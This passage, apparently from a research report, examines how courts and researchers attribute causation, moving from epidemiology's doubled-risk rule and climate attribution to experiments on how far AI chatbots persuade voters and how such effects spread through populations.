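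Richard Doll, who had studied smoking with Hill, thought that researchers could say only how much an exposure had raised a person's risk, not whether it had caused that person's disease. *Small Relative Risks and Causation*, from the same lawyer's blog, objects that doctors constantly use group results to make decisions about individuals. They do, but a doctor choosing a treatment needs to predict its effect, which doesn't require knowing which earlier patients it saved.

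A more cautious version of the rule treats the attributable fraction as a minimum. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a smoking case in South Korea's Supreme Court, argues that a relative risk above 2 puts the probability of causation above 50% if the patient is typical of the people studied and nothing else about the case counts against causation. A relative risk below 2 doesn't show that the probability is below 50%, because the true probability may be higher than the attributable fraction.

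### Illness that would have come later

The fraction can be too low because an exposure may bring forward an illness that would have happened anyway. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) gives the example of military personnel exposed to radiation by a nuclear weapons test. Over the next 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, whereas 18 would have done so without the radiation. The relative risk is 24/18, or about 1.33, and the attributable fraction is 6/24, or 25%, but these figures are consistent with two very different accounts of what the radiation did.

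In the first story, the radiation made every case of leukaemia occur five years early. No cases occurred in the first five years after the test, and six occurred in the last five. Without the radiation, those six people would have been free of leukaemia when the 20 years ended, and the other 18 would have fallen ill later, but within the period. The radiation therefore contributed to all 24 cases, although only six were excess cases.

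In the second story, the radiation caused mutations that gave six people leukaemia and played no part in the other 18 cases. The attributable fraction is still 25%, but the radiation contributed to only a quarter of the cases. A bigger study wouldn't help, because both stories predict the same number of cases with and without exposure. Only knowledge of how radiation causes leukaemia could show which story is right.

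The doubled-risk rule would reject all 24 claims here, even if the radiation had taken years of healthy life from every claimant. Paying each patient 25% of full damages doesn't solve the problem either. In the first story, all of them would get far too little, and in the second, most would get too much and the rest too little. Schachtman Law replies to Greenland that such possibilities don't relieve claimants of the burden of proof. That burden explains why a claimant with weak evidence loses, but it doesn't justify telling her that the radiation probably had nothing to do with her illness.

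The objection matters less for elections than for disease. Greenland and Robins say that the excess share is the right measure when it only matters whether something has happened by a fixed date. Their example is whether a baby dies by the end of delivery. Elections also have a fixed date. If a chatbot persuades a voter to support A in March, and she would have decided to support A without it before voting in May, the chatbot has not added a vote for A.

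But changing her mind early can still have effects. She might give money to A's campaign in April or persuade her sister, and if thousands of people switch early, A may look like a serious contender in the polls. With vaccination, delay alone can cause harm. A child whose parents put off a measles vaccine for six months may catch measles in the meantime, even if the year's vaccination rate ends up the same.

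The attributable fractions for different causes can also add up to more than 100%. Some people get lung cancer only because they both smoked and breathed asbestos, and these patients count fully towards the fraction for each cause. Similarly, if some voters switched only because they heard a chatbot's argument as well as a friend's advice, each influence could account for all of those switches. So if an expert attributes 60% of the switched votes to a chatbot, other influences could still account for more than 40%.

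### Bounds on the probability of necessity

A but-for test asks about the probability of necessity, which is the probability that an event that did happen would not have happened without the exposure. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how much statistics can reveal about it. If the exposed and unexposed groups are otherwise comparable, as they should be in a randomised experiment, and the exposure doesn't lower the overall risk, the probability of necessity (PN) lies between two limits:

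1 − 1/RR ≤ PN ≤ (1 − *p*₀)/*p*₁, or 1 if that is smaller.

The attributable fraction is the lower limit on the probability that the exposure caused the event. A relative risk above 2 therefore guarantees a probability above 50% when the groups are comparable. Tian and Pearl call the courts' rule a conservative reading of "more probable than not".

To see why there is a range, suppose that 60 of every 100 people who talk to a chatbot vote for A, compared with 50 of every 100 who don't, which gives a relative risk of 1.2. At one extreme, the chatbot moves some people to A and none away. Then 50 of A's 60 voters would have chosen A anyway and the chatbot won the other 10, so the probability that it won a given one of the 60 votes is 10/60, about 17%.

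At the other extreme, the chatbot wins many people over and puts many others off. All 40 people who didn't vote for A would have done so without the chatbot. Since 50 people would have voted for A without it, only 10 of them are among A's 60 voters, and the chatbot won over the other 50. The probability is now 50/60, or about 83%. The experiment can't distinguish between these extremes because nobody can observe the same person voting both with and without the chatbot.

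The range narrows to one value, the attributable fraction, if the exposed and unexposed groups are comparable and the exposure never prevents the outcome. Tian and Pearl call the second assumption monotonicity, and epidemiologists call it "no prevention". It is reasonable for asbestos and cancer but doubtful for political persuasion, because some people react to a pushy argument by moving the other way. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the bounds to outcomes with several ordered levels, which could suit a survey that measures support on a scale.

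Tian and Pearl also found that combining an experiment with records of people who chose for themselves can reveal more than either alone. In their invented lawsuit, a patient died after taking a drug. In an experiment, 16 of every 1,000 patients who had to take the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who had to go without it. The attributable fraction is only 12.5%, which seems to favor the manufacturer. But among patients who chose for themselves, half of whom took the drug, 2 of every 1,000 users died, compared with 28 of every 1,000 non-users.

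The experiment shows that 1.4% of all patients would die without the drug. Twenty-eight non-users died, which is also 1.4% of the 2,000 patients. They account for everyone who would have died without the drug, so it must have killed the users who died. The probability of necessity is 100%, eight times the figure from the experiment alone. Tian and Pearl made up these numbers to illustrate the point, but people also choose whether to use a chatbot, and those who do may be unusually easy or hard to persuade. To do the same analysis for a chatbot, a researcher would need surveys of how users and non-users voted.

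Uncertainty about individual voters does not matter for deciding who won. In both extremes of the chatbot example, A gains 10 votes for every 100 people who use it. An experiment measures that net gain directly, even if nobody can tell whose vote changed. An election court then has to decide whether the net gain exceeded what A needed to win, which is a question about a single event with no group of similar elections to compare it with.

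### One hot summer

Climate scientists have the same problem, because there is only one Earth and its summers happen once. In 2007, the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), a review of climate science for governments, held that nobody could attribute an individual extreme event to human influence, but that one might attribute a change in its probability. The method is to do with a computer what nobody can do with the planet:

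1. Simulate the climate many times with the greenhouse gases and other pollutants that people have actually emitted, and count how often the event occurs.
2. Simulate it again without human influence, and count again.
3. Divide the first frequency by the second to get the relative risk, and work out the attributable fraction from that.

For example, if 8 of every 1,000 simulated summers were extremely hot with human influence and 2 of every 1,000 without it, the relative risk would be 4 and the attributable fraction 75%. The researchers decide which simulations include the emissions, so confounding is not a problem, but the model itself could be wrong.

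Stott, Stone and Allen (2004), in *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*, applied this approach to Europe's exceptionally hot summer of 2003. To define the event, they chose a threshold for average summer temperature across a large part of the continent that only 2003 had exceeded since records began in 1851. They concluded with more than 90% confidence that human influence had at least doubled the risk of such a summer.

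That conclusion involves two different probabilities. A doubled risk corresponds to an attributable fraction of at least 50%, which measures the link between emissions and the heatwave. The 90% is how sure the researchers were that the risk had doubled, much as a standard of proof is how sure a judge must be.

Later accounts differ on the study's best estimate. The Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Attribution of singular weather events to climate change* gives a relative risk of 4, with a range from 2 to 10, and so an attributable fraction of 75%. A slide from Oxford University gives a best guess of 6 to 10, which would make the fraction 83% to 90%. In both accounts, the risk at least doubled. According to the slide, the model divided Europe into squares about 250 km across, so the result applies to average temperatures over a season and a large area, not to what happened in one town.

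### A lake above Huaraz

The difficulty in *Lliuya v RWE* was moving from risk across a whole continent to risk at one person's house. The higher regional court in Hamm, Germany, decided the case in May 2025 (Oberlandesgericht Hamm, 2025). Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, part-owns a house in Huaraz, Peru, about 25 km from a lake fed by a melting glacier. A flood from the lake killed several thousand people in 1941. Lliuya wanted the German energy company RWE to pay part of the cost of protecting his property, in proportion to its share of the world's greenhouse gas emissions.

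A lower court applied the but-for test and dismissed the claim in 2016 because the alleged danger would still exist without RWE's emissions. Lliuya's lawyers argued for a modified test, under which it was enough that the danger would have been smaller without them. The Hamm court accepted that a company like RWE could in principle be liable. According to C2LI (2025), a series of briefs on climate cases, the judges considered RWE's 0.38% of industrial carbon dioxide emissions significant because no single emitter is responsible for more than 3.6%. They did not think this would make everybody liable, because they put an average German's contribution at 0.0000000628%.

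Lliuya still lost, because he couldn't prove that his house was in enough danger. The court-appointed experts put the chance of a flood threatening it at about 1% over the next 30 years, and the court thought the true risk was even lower because several of their assumptions had favoured him. One dispute was over whether thawing permafrost was making the slopes above the lake unstable. The experts had planned to drill into the slopes, but the local authorities had not given permission and the cost was too high. Nobody had the long-term measurements needed for a reliable answer, and the judges refused to presume in Lliuya's favour that the permafrost was there.

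The claim failed at this point, so the court never had to assess the science linking emissions to the melting of that particular glacier. Its view on liability was therefore not necessary to the result and doesn't bind other courts, as Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green?* (2025) points out. RWE (2025) said that campaigners had failed to set a precedent. That is formally right, but the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, expects other German courts to have to engage with the reasoning (*Haftung für globale Emissionen?*, 2025).

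The case suggests that a court may accept one small contribution among many as a cause, which would help someone challenging an AI campaign. But a court may also reject a sound general theory for lack of local measurements, and a challenger who can't get data from a platform is in much the same position as Lliuya was without the boreholes. The remedy also doesn't transfer to elections, because a company responsible for 0.38% of emissions can pay 0.38% of the cost of lowering a lake, but a court can't remove a winning candidate from office in proportion to a campaign's influence.

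### Running an election twice

A forecast is the nearest thing to a climate simulation for an election. Suppose forecasters expected A and B to tie, and their forecasts of the margin have a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points. Without an AI campaign, A's chance of winning was 50%. A covert campaign then adds 0.8 points to A's margin by switching about 16,000 of the four million voters. That is a quarter of a standard deviation (0.8/3.2 = 0.25), which raises A's chance of winning to 60%.

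The relative risk of an A victory is 60/50 = 1.2, and the attributable fraction is 0.2/1.2, or about 17%. If the election were held 100 times with the campaign, A would win about 60 times and would have won 50 of those without it. As long as the campaign never reduces A's vote, 17% is also the probability of necessity, given only the forecast and A's victory.

The same campaign gives very different figures if A starts further behind:

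| A's expected position without the campaign | Chance of winning without it | Chance with it | Relative risk | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level with B | 50% | 60% | 1.2 | 17% |
| 5 points behind | 5.9% | 9.5% | 1.6 | 38% |
| 10 points behind | 0.09% | 0.20% | 2.3 | 56% |

A campaign passes the doubled-risk test only if it more than doubles a candidate's chance of winning. The campaign for the candidate with almost no chance passes, although it added barely a tenth of a percentage point. The other campaign raised its candidate's chance from 50% to 60% and fails. No campaign for that candidate could pass, because even a certain victory would only double a 50% chance.

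The arithmetic is correct. If a candidate with almost no chance wins, something unusual must have happened, and the campaign is more likely to be the cause than in a race that either side could have won. But this makes the doubled-risk rule a poor guide to which campaigns are dangerous. The calculation also ignores the official count. A won the invented election by one point, so a campaign known to have added exactly 0.8 points didn't decide it.

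### What the forecast leaves out

Climate researchers can remove emissions from a simulation because physics describes how greenhouse gases trap heat. An election forecast usually combines polls with the past errors of similar polls. It doesn't model how a chatbot changes a person's mind, so it has no comparable part to remove. The 0.8 points in the example would have to come from experiments or from data on the campaign. The forecast only converts that estimate of votes into a probability and adds no evidence that the campaign worked.

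Applying an estimate from elsewhere is risky. Greenland and Robins warn against treating attributable fractions as constants of nature, because they depend on the population. For example, the gene for phenylketonuria causes severe intellectual disability only in people whose diet contains enough phenylalanine, so the fraction of cases due to the gene is close to zero where everyone eats very little phenylalanine. Similarly, a chatbot that wins over many undecided voters in an experiment may win over very few in a country where nearly everyone has already decided.

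Another weakness is that the attributable fraction depends on how much the forecasters know. In a climate simulation, much of the variation between summers is real variation in the weather, but the standard deviation of 3.2 points in the election example partly reflects the forecasters' uncertainty. If better polling halved it to 1.6 points, the same campaign would raise A's chance from 50% to 69%, and the attributable fraction would be 28% instead of 17%. Two experts could therefore give a court these different figures while agreeing on how many votes the campaign had won.

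Election forecasters also have much less data to check their models against than climate scientists do. Stott and colleagues used a temperature record that covered every summer since 1851. A country might hold a national election every four years, each time with new candidates, and very few past elections have involved persuasive chatbots. Polls taken after a covert campaign began already include some of its effect, so a forecast based on them does not estimate what would have happened without the campaign.

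Finally, an election differs from the climate because people respond strategically to what others do. B's campaign may change its message or spend more money when it notices that A is gaining, and a journalist may expose the operation. Tian and Pearl caution that their bounds can guide future decisions only if the underlying conditions stay fixed. They consider this reasonable for a patient's body but less so for an economy, where people constantly react to events and to each other. Conditions in an election campaign seem at least as changeable as those in an economy.

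### Small shifts in large populations

The doubled-risk rule is about individuals and can be misleading about populations. In 1985 the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose explained that a small risk affecting many people can cause more illness than a large risk affecting a few. One of his examples was Down's syndrome, which is much more common among the babies of older mothers. Mothers under 30 still had about half of the affected babies, because they had so many more babies overall.

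Rose also pointed out that a cause is harder to detect the more widespread it is. If everybody smoked 20 cigarettes a day, comparing people with and without lung cancer would suggest that the disease was genetic, because genes would be among the few differences between them. If nearly every voter used an AI assistant with a slight political slant, its effect would be difficult to study for the same reason. There would be hardly any unexposed voters, although comparing heavy users with light users might reveal something.

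A campaign can decide an election by shifting a small share of a large number of voters. Suppose A beats B by 40,000 votes out of four million. One campaign had long conversations with 10,000 people and moved 30% of them from B to A. That switched 3,000 votes, far too few to overturn the margin. Another campaign reached all four million voters and moved a net 20,001 of them, about half of one percent, from B to A. This raised A's total from 1,999,999 to 2,020,000, a relative risk of 1.01, so the attributable fraction for any one of A's votes is about 1%. A would have lost without the second campaign, even though it almost certainly made no difference to any given A voter's choice.

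## What do experiments show about AI's power to persuade?

If a campaign decides an election by swaying half of one percent of voters, its effect can't be detected from any one person's vote, so a court would need another way to estimate how many people it swayed. The best evidence on how far AI can influence people comes from randomised experiments, in which conversations with chatbots have changed opinions and led people to sign petitions and give money. But no published experiment appears to have measured whether a persuasive chatbot changed anyone's actual vote.

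People who choose to discuss an election with a chatbot may differ in many ways from people who don't. But if a coin toss decides who talks to it, a candidate's supporters and wavering voters are equally likely to be in either group, so a difference in the groups' views afterward that is too large to be chance must come from the conversation.

An experiment is strong evidence of general causation. It measures the average effect on participants, under the study's conditions, relative to a comparison group. That group may have had a neutral chat, watched an advertisement or talked to an AI that argued for the other side, and each of these sets a different counterfactual.

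### Arguments about policy

In the largest of the studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the most advanced models raised agreement by about 9 to 12 points. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) report an estimate of 16 points for an AI that used every technique at once, and 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

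Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly better than a generic one, but that study was smaller and could easily have missed a difference of three points. The two studies roughly agree about tailoring messages to the individual, which added less than half a point in the larger study.

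Other details of the set-up mattered more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because the company had trained them differently in the later stages. The researchers also had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies from a small open model. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched a leading commercial system. To apply an experimental estimate to a real campaign, an investigator therefore needs to know which version of the AI the campaigners used and how they set it up. A suspect without access to the best models could still have run a persuasive campaign.

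The instructions given to an AI also don't reliably predict how persuasive it will be. In the *Science* study, telling models to provide facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, although it made their claims less accurate. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) used the same instruction in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and found no overall increase in persuasion. It seemed to make Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 more persuasive but cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 almost in half.

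Chen and his co-authors tested seven models on 19,145 people and measured the share who supported a policy, rather than average support on a scale. In their first experiment, chatbots increased support for offering illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with an unrelated video. A campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds increased it by 13.5 points. On the minimum wage, the chatbots had an effect of 13.6 points and the advertisement 5.9, but the researchers had to take the advertisement's figure from an earlier study because of a technical fault.

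The AI's added effect is much smaller than its total effect if the campaign would otherwise have shown people advertisements. On immigration, the advertisement alone had two thirds of the AI's effect. But the researchers measured both effects in people who had agreed to view the material, and outside a study many would skip the advertisement or ignore the chatbot.

### What is a point worth in votes?

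Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, tested arguments about candidates during real campaigns. They recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, 1,530 Canadians before the 2025 federal election and 2,118 Poles before the 2025 presidential election. Each person had a short conversation with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. On a 100-point preference scale, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025).

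These are points on a preference scale, which are easily mistaken for percentage points of the vote. Scientific American quoted David Rand, one of the researchers, as saying that the AI moved people "on the order of a couple of percentage points", although the experiment he was describing used the preference scale. Suppose 100 voters place themselves between 0 (certain to vote for B) and 100 (certain to vote for A), and each votes for whichever candidate is nearer. The same average shift towards A can change every vote if all the voters start just below 50, or none if they all start far below it.

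| What the AI does | Average shift | Votes that change |
|---|---|---|
| Moves all 100 voters from 20 to 23 | 3 points | 0 |
| Moves three voters from 0 to 100 and nobody else | 3 points | 3 |
| Moves all 100 voters from 49 to 52 | 3 points | 100 |

Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. Participants who talked to an AI that favoured a candidate were more likely to choose that candidate than those whose AI favoured the rival. The difference was 2 to 3 percentage points in the United States, 8 to 10 in Canada and 6 to 9 in Poland.

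Even these figures overstate what one campaign would add, because they compare two opposing campaigns with each other. A but-for test requires removing one campaign and leaving everything else unchanged, and the change in each person's answers from before to after the chat comes closer to that. In the United States, the share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 points after a pro-Harris conversation, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points after a pro-Trump one. In Canada, the rises were 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre. The Poilievre figure fell to 2.5 when the researchers told the AI not to use facts and evidence. These before-and-after figures have no control group, but not much else could have changed people's minds in the few minutes between the two questions.

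The covert campaign in the invented election reached 500,000 voters and had to switch 4% of them to overturn the margin. The American figures are below 4% and the Canadian ones are above it. But if the AI had gained its votes from people who would otherwise have stayed at home or backed a minor candidate, it would have needed 8%. None of these before-and-after figures is that high. These comparisons also assume that all 500,000 voters had a proper conversation with the AI and voted immediately afterwards.

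### AI against expert humans

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled persuaders who had strong reasons to try. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. The first three experiments measured opinions on a 100-point scale, with a neutral chat as the baseline.

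| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many of them then had about eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI, but still lost by 4.1 points.

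The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. That could matter for covert campaigns, since a bot posing as an ordinary person may have to keep to a similar length and speed.

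These results also help with the baseline problem. In the invented election, human campaigners with the same budget would have switched 8,000 voters, compared with the AI's 25,000. The experiments suggest that most of this gap would come from the AI holding more conversations, because the debaters had nearly two thirds of the AI's effect per conversation.

Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). A court would therefore learn very little by asking voters whether a chatbot had misled them.

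### From opinions to actions

Votes are actions, so the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which measured actions, are closer to what an election court needs. They involved 14,779 British adults, in September 2025 and March 2026. Leading AI models tried to get some of them to sign a real petition, on subjects ranging from nuclear weapons to the treatment of pigs, while a control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling. The persuasion attempts raised the signing rate by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, counting only participants who went to a separate website and entered a name and email address.

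In the study with human experts, the AI also increased donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus. Canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity increased them by 7 pence.

The petition experiments give reason to doubt that votes can be inferred from polls. In the first, instructing the AI to give facts about the issue moved support for the petition almost three times as far as other instructions did, but produced no more signatures. In the second, which compared eight strategies, giving facts was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures. It raised signatures by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for the most effective strategy, which let the AI combine all the techniques.

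Neither experiment found a detectable correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing, but that is weak evidence on its own. The second experiment measured a correlation of 0.18 across only eight strategies, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The direct comparison between instructions is more convincing because it included thousands of people and randomly assigned the instruction each person's AI followed.

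Estimates of how many votes an AI moved usually start with how far it moved opinion, then assume that a certain share of people who change their minds also change their votes. The petition results undermine that assumption. No single conversion rate can be right if one instruction changes opinions three times as much as another and yields the same number of signatures. An estimate made this way could be too high or too low, because a campaign that moves the polls may gain few votes, and one that barely moves them may still bring out thousands of supporters. However, the correlation compares versions of the AI rather than individuals, so it doesn't rule out that people who changed their minds were more likely to sign.

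Opinions moved mainly among the unconvinced, while petition signing rose mainly among existing supporters. This suggests that AI may be better at mobilising people than its effect on opinions implies. In an election, though, many supporters would vote anyway. Most of the Americans in the *Nature* study said they were already 100% likely to vote. For them, talking to an AI on their own side rather than the other side raised that likelihood by less than one point on a 100-point scale. Among less certain supporters, it rose by 4 to 5 points. Petition signing has more room to grow, and people could sign within minutes of the AI's request, without having to remember to go to a polling station the following week.

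### Weeks and months later

Most of these results come from questions people answered straight after the conversation. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained. In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, researchers went back to participants from the contest with expert humans after five to ten months. The AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

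The evidence is less clear for candidates. Lin and colleagues estimated that about a third of the change in Americans' preferences remained more than a month later. They based this on whether the people whose answers changed most on the day still gave changed answers at the follow-up. They argue that this method is better at detecting a partly faded effect, but it loses some of the protection of random assignment. Someone who marked the wrong point on the scale at first but answered correctly both times afterward would look as if the AI had lastingly persuaded them.

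Directly comparing the two randomly assigned groups avoids that problem, and this comparison found no statistically significant difference in candidate preference at the follow-up. People who had talked to the pro-Harris AI were still 3 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris, but the comparison found no matching effect for Trump. It is reasonable to accept that some persuasion lasts a month, but not to rely on the figure of one third.

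The dates in a campaign's server logs therefore matter, because a conversation in the last days before a vote should affect the vote much more than the same conversation six months earlier. Repeated conversations might make the effect last, but these studies didn't test that.

### When people know that it is an AI

If a campaign broke the law only by hiding its use of AI, a court needs to know what difference disclosure would have made. People can be persuaded by something they know is a machine. Lin's American participants knew they were talking to an AI, but not that it was biased. According to the study's supplement, the researchers described the AI to them as neutral beforehand and revealed its instructions only at the end. This contradicts Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025), which states that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

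None of these experiments randomly assigned which participants were told that their partner was an AI. The closest evidence is earlier work on written messages, cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive.

People dislike political outreach by AI. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) described a campaign's planned outreach to 1,800 American and 1,800 British participants, telling some that a human would contact them and others that a chatbot would. Participants rated the chatbot more than half a point less acceptable on a seven-point scale and thought worse of the organisation behind it, but they were no less willing to take part. Their disapproval doesn't show that the chatbot would have persuaded them less. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-generated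 messages can persuade humans on policy issues* that making people think more highly of a message does not necessarily change their attitudes. Making them think less of it may not reduce its effect either.

On this evidence, someone challenging a result would struggle to prove that a missing "written by AI" label changed it. A label naming the campaign's sponsor might have a larger effect, particularly if the sponsor was a foreign government, but these experiments didn't test that kind of label.

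### Outside a paid survey

Participants in these studies were paid, knew they were in a study and, in most cases, heard only one side. Each of these conditions could inflate the results.

The pay may matter less than it seems once a conversation has begun. In the *Science* study, people could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, but they stayed for an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes. The pay did get them to start the conversation, and a real campaign would have to do that some other way. In their petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that this kind of engagement may be hard to achieve on a large scale outside a paid survey.

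Participants who know they are in a study could give the answers they think the researchers want. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that this would be a hard way to explain an effect still detectable months later. The petition results also partly address the concern, since people are unlikely to give a campaign group their name and email address just to please researchers.

The hardest problem to dismiss is that the chatbots had no opponent. Lin and colleagues built chatbots for both candidates, but each participant talked to only one. Voters in a real election might hear from both, as well as from friends and the news, and the two chatbots' effects could largely cancel out. But AI has improved since these experiments, so a current model might be more persuasive than those tested.

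Researchers could settle much of this with a field experiment, randomly choosing which registered voters an AI contacts during a real campaign and then checking official records of who voted. Ballots are secret, so to measure whom people voted for, researchers would have to randomly choose whole voting districts for AI contact and compare their vote counts with those of other districts. No published academic study of a persuasive chatbot appears to have done either. Campaigns reportedly already use AI to exchange text messages with voters, and the company Convos has issued a case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, but Convos sells the product it describes.

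In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly gave California voters either a chatbot based on the official voter guide or an ordinary digital guide around the November 2024 referendums. The chatbot helped people answer detailed questions about the proposals, but it was meant to inform voters, not to persuade them to take a side.

Ordinary text messages raised turnout in the 2018 American midterm elections by 0.25 percentage points, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly, study finds*. A two-way conversation with an AI might well have a larger effect. If the effect were no larger, researchers would need roughly 600,000 voters in each group to have a good chance of detecting it, or fewer if they also used each person's voting history. That may be one reason nobody has published such a field experiment.

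The experiments support the third of the five links between an AI system and a changed result. The evidence is strong that AI can change people's views, good that it can prompt small and immediate actions, and indirect for votes. The researchers created the first two links themselves by running the AI and paying people to talk to it, whereas an investigator would have to prove both from logs and platform records. For the fourth link, the experiments measure a net effect among their own participants. That would match the effect on a whole electorate only if the participants resembled the voters the campaign reached and those voters influenced nobody else. The experiments can't test the fifth link because none of them had an election result that could change.

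## Do effects on individuals add up to an effect on society?

The simplest way to estimate an election effect from an experiment is to multiply the effect per person by the number of people exposed. If a chatbot wins over a net 4% of the people who talk to it, and 500,000 voters talk to it, it has switched a net 20,000 votes. This estimate is right only if one person's conversation with the chatbot doesn't affect anyone else's vote, which statisticians call the no-interference assumption.

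Persuasion often spreads to people who were not themselves exposed, an effect called a spillover. A woman convinced by a chatbot may convince her husband, who has never used it. *Social networks and voter turnout* describes an experiment in which canvassers visited homes with two registered voters and urged one of them to vote. About 60% of the effect passed to the other person. If the husband is in an experiment's control group, his changed vote makes the treatment and control groups more alike, so the measured effect shrinks.

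### The Facebook turnout experiment

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) is the best-known measurement of spillover in an election. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, about 60 million Facebook users saw a message encouraging them to vote, with an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had clicked it. Another 611,000 saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. The researchers then checked public voting records for 6.3 million users.

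The message with faces raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, while the version without them made no measurable difference. Bond and colleagues measured the effect on friends by comparing the friends of people who had received the message with the friends of people who, by chance, had not. A user was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote for each close friend who received the message. Other Facebook friends had no detectable effect. They estimated that the message produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through close friends.

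Comparing people who saw the message with people who didn't would have missed most of this effect. Nearly everybody in the control group had close friends who had seen the message, so the spillover raised turnout in both groups and cancelled out of the comparison. Turnout differed by 0.39 percentage points between the groups, and friends' influence added an estimated 1.8 more.

Neither estimate is precise. The direct effect could plausibly be from 0.06 to 0.72 points, and chance alone could have produced an apparent effect of up to about 0.17 points per close friend. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election and again found an increase in voting (*Social influence and political mobilization*).

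In the invented election, suppose the AI campaign directly brought out 8,000 extra supporters of A, far short of the 40,000 votes it needed. If spillover multiplied this as much as it did on Facebook, the total would be about 45,000, enough to decide the election. But an investigator couldn't simply assume the same multiplier, because the Facebook message showed people their friends' faces and gave them a public button to click, whereas a chatbot conversation is private. Some of the friends who turned out through spillover might also be B voters.

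### When effects cancel out

Other people's reactions can also reduce the total effect. Suppose the covert campaign switches 25,000 voters to A, but a newspaper exposes it the week before the vote, and in response 6,000 people who never saw its messages switch from A to B. A's net gain is then 19,000 switched voters, just under what it needed. Even an experiment that measured the chatbot's effect on each user perfectly could lead to the wrong conclusion about who would have won.

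The effects of rival campaigns can also cancel out. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election, in a study of 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. They found no detectable effect on political knowledge or polarisation. But they removed both sides' advertisements, whereas a but-for test concerns what would have happened if only one side's had disappeared. The experiment could therefore have found no effect even if both campaigns were effective.

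### Do trials understate effects on society?

Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, argue that trials on individuals cannot settle how social media affects society. They name four difficulties:

- **Collective outcomes.** People produce these by interacting, so the total can differ from the sum of the individual effects. The Facebook turnout experiment is their example, because the total was more than five times the direct effect.
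- **Effects that outlast their cause.** If long-time users of Duolingo, a language app, stopped for a week, they would remember nearly everything. It would be wrong to conclude that the app had taught them nothing.
- **Feedback.** YouTube's algorithm learns what a person likes, its recommendations change what she likes, and it then learns from that. Observing her choices at one moment can't separate the two influences.
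- **Spillover.** Someone whose feed shows posts in chronological order still sees what friends found through the algorithm and shared.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect these difficulties to push results towards zero in most cases. Their expectation is convincing for the last example, because the control and treatment groups end up seeing similar things. It is also convincing for trials that take something away, if people are slow to lose what they have learned.

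Effects on individuals don't always add up to an effect on society. One of their own examples is a two-week trial of giving up smoking, which would find weight gain and irritability but miss the health benefits, and so get the direction of the effect wrong as well as its size. They also accept that trials probably overestimate how well remedies for misinformation work. Fact-checking notes written by users reduce sharing in trials, but a model fitted to data from the 2020 US election predicted that the notes would hardly change what people saw, because influential accounts had often spread a post widely before any note appeared.

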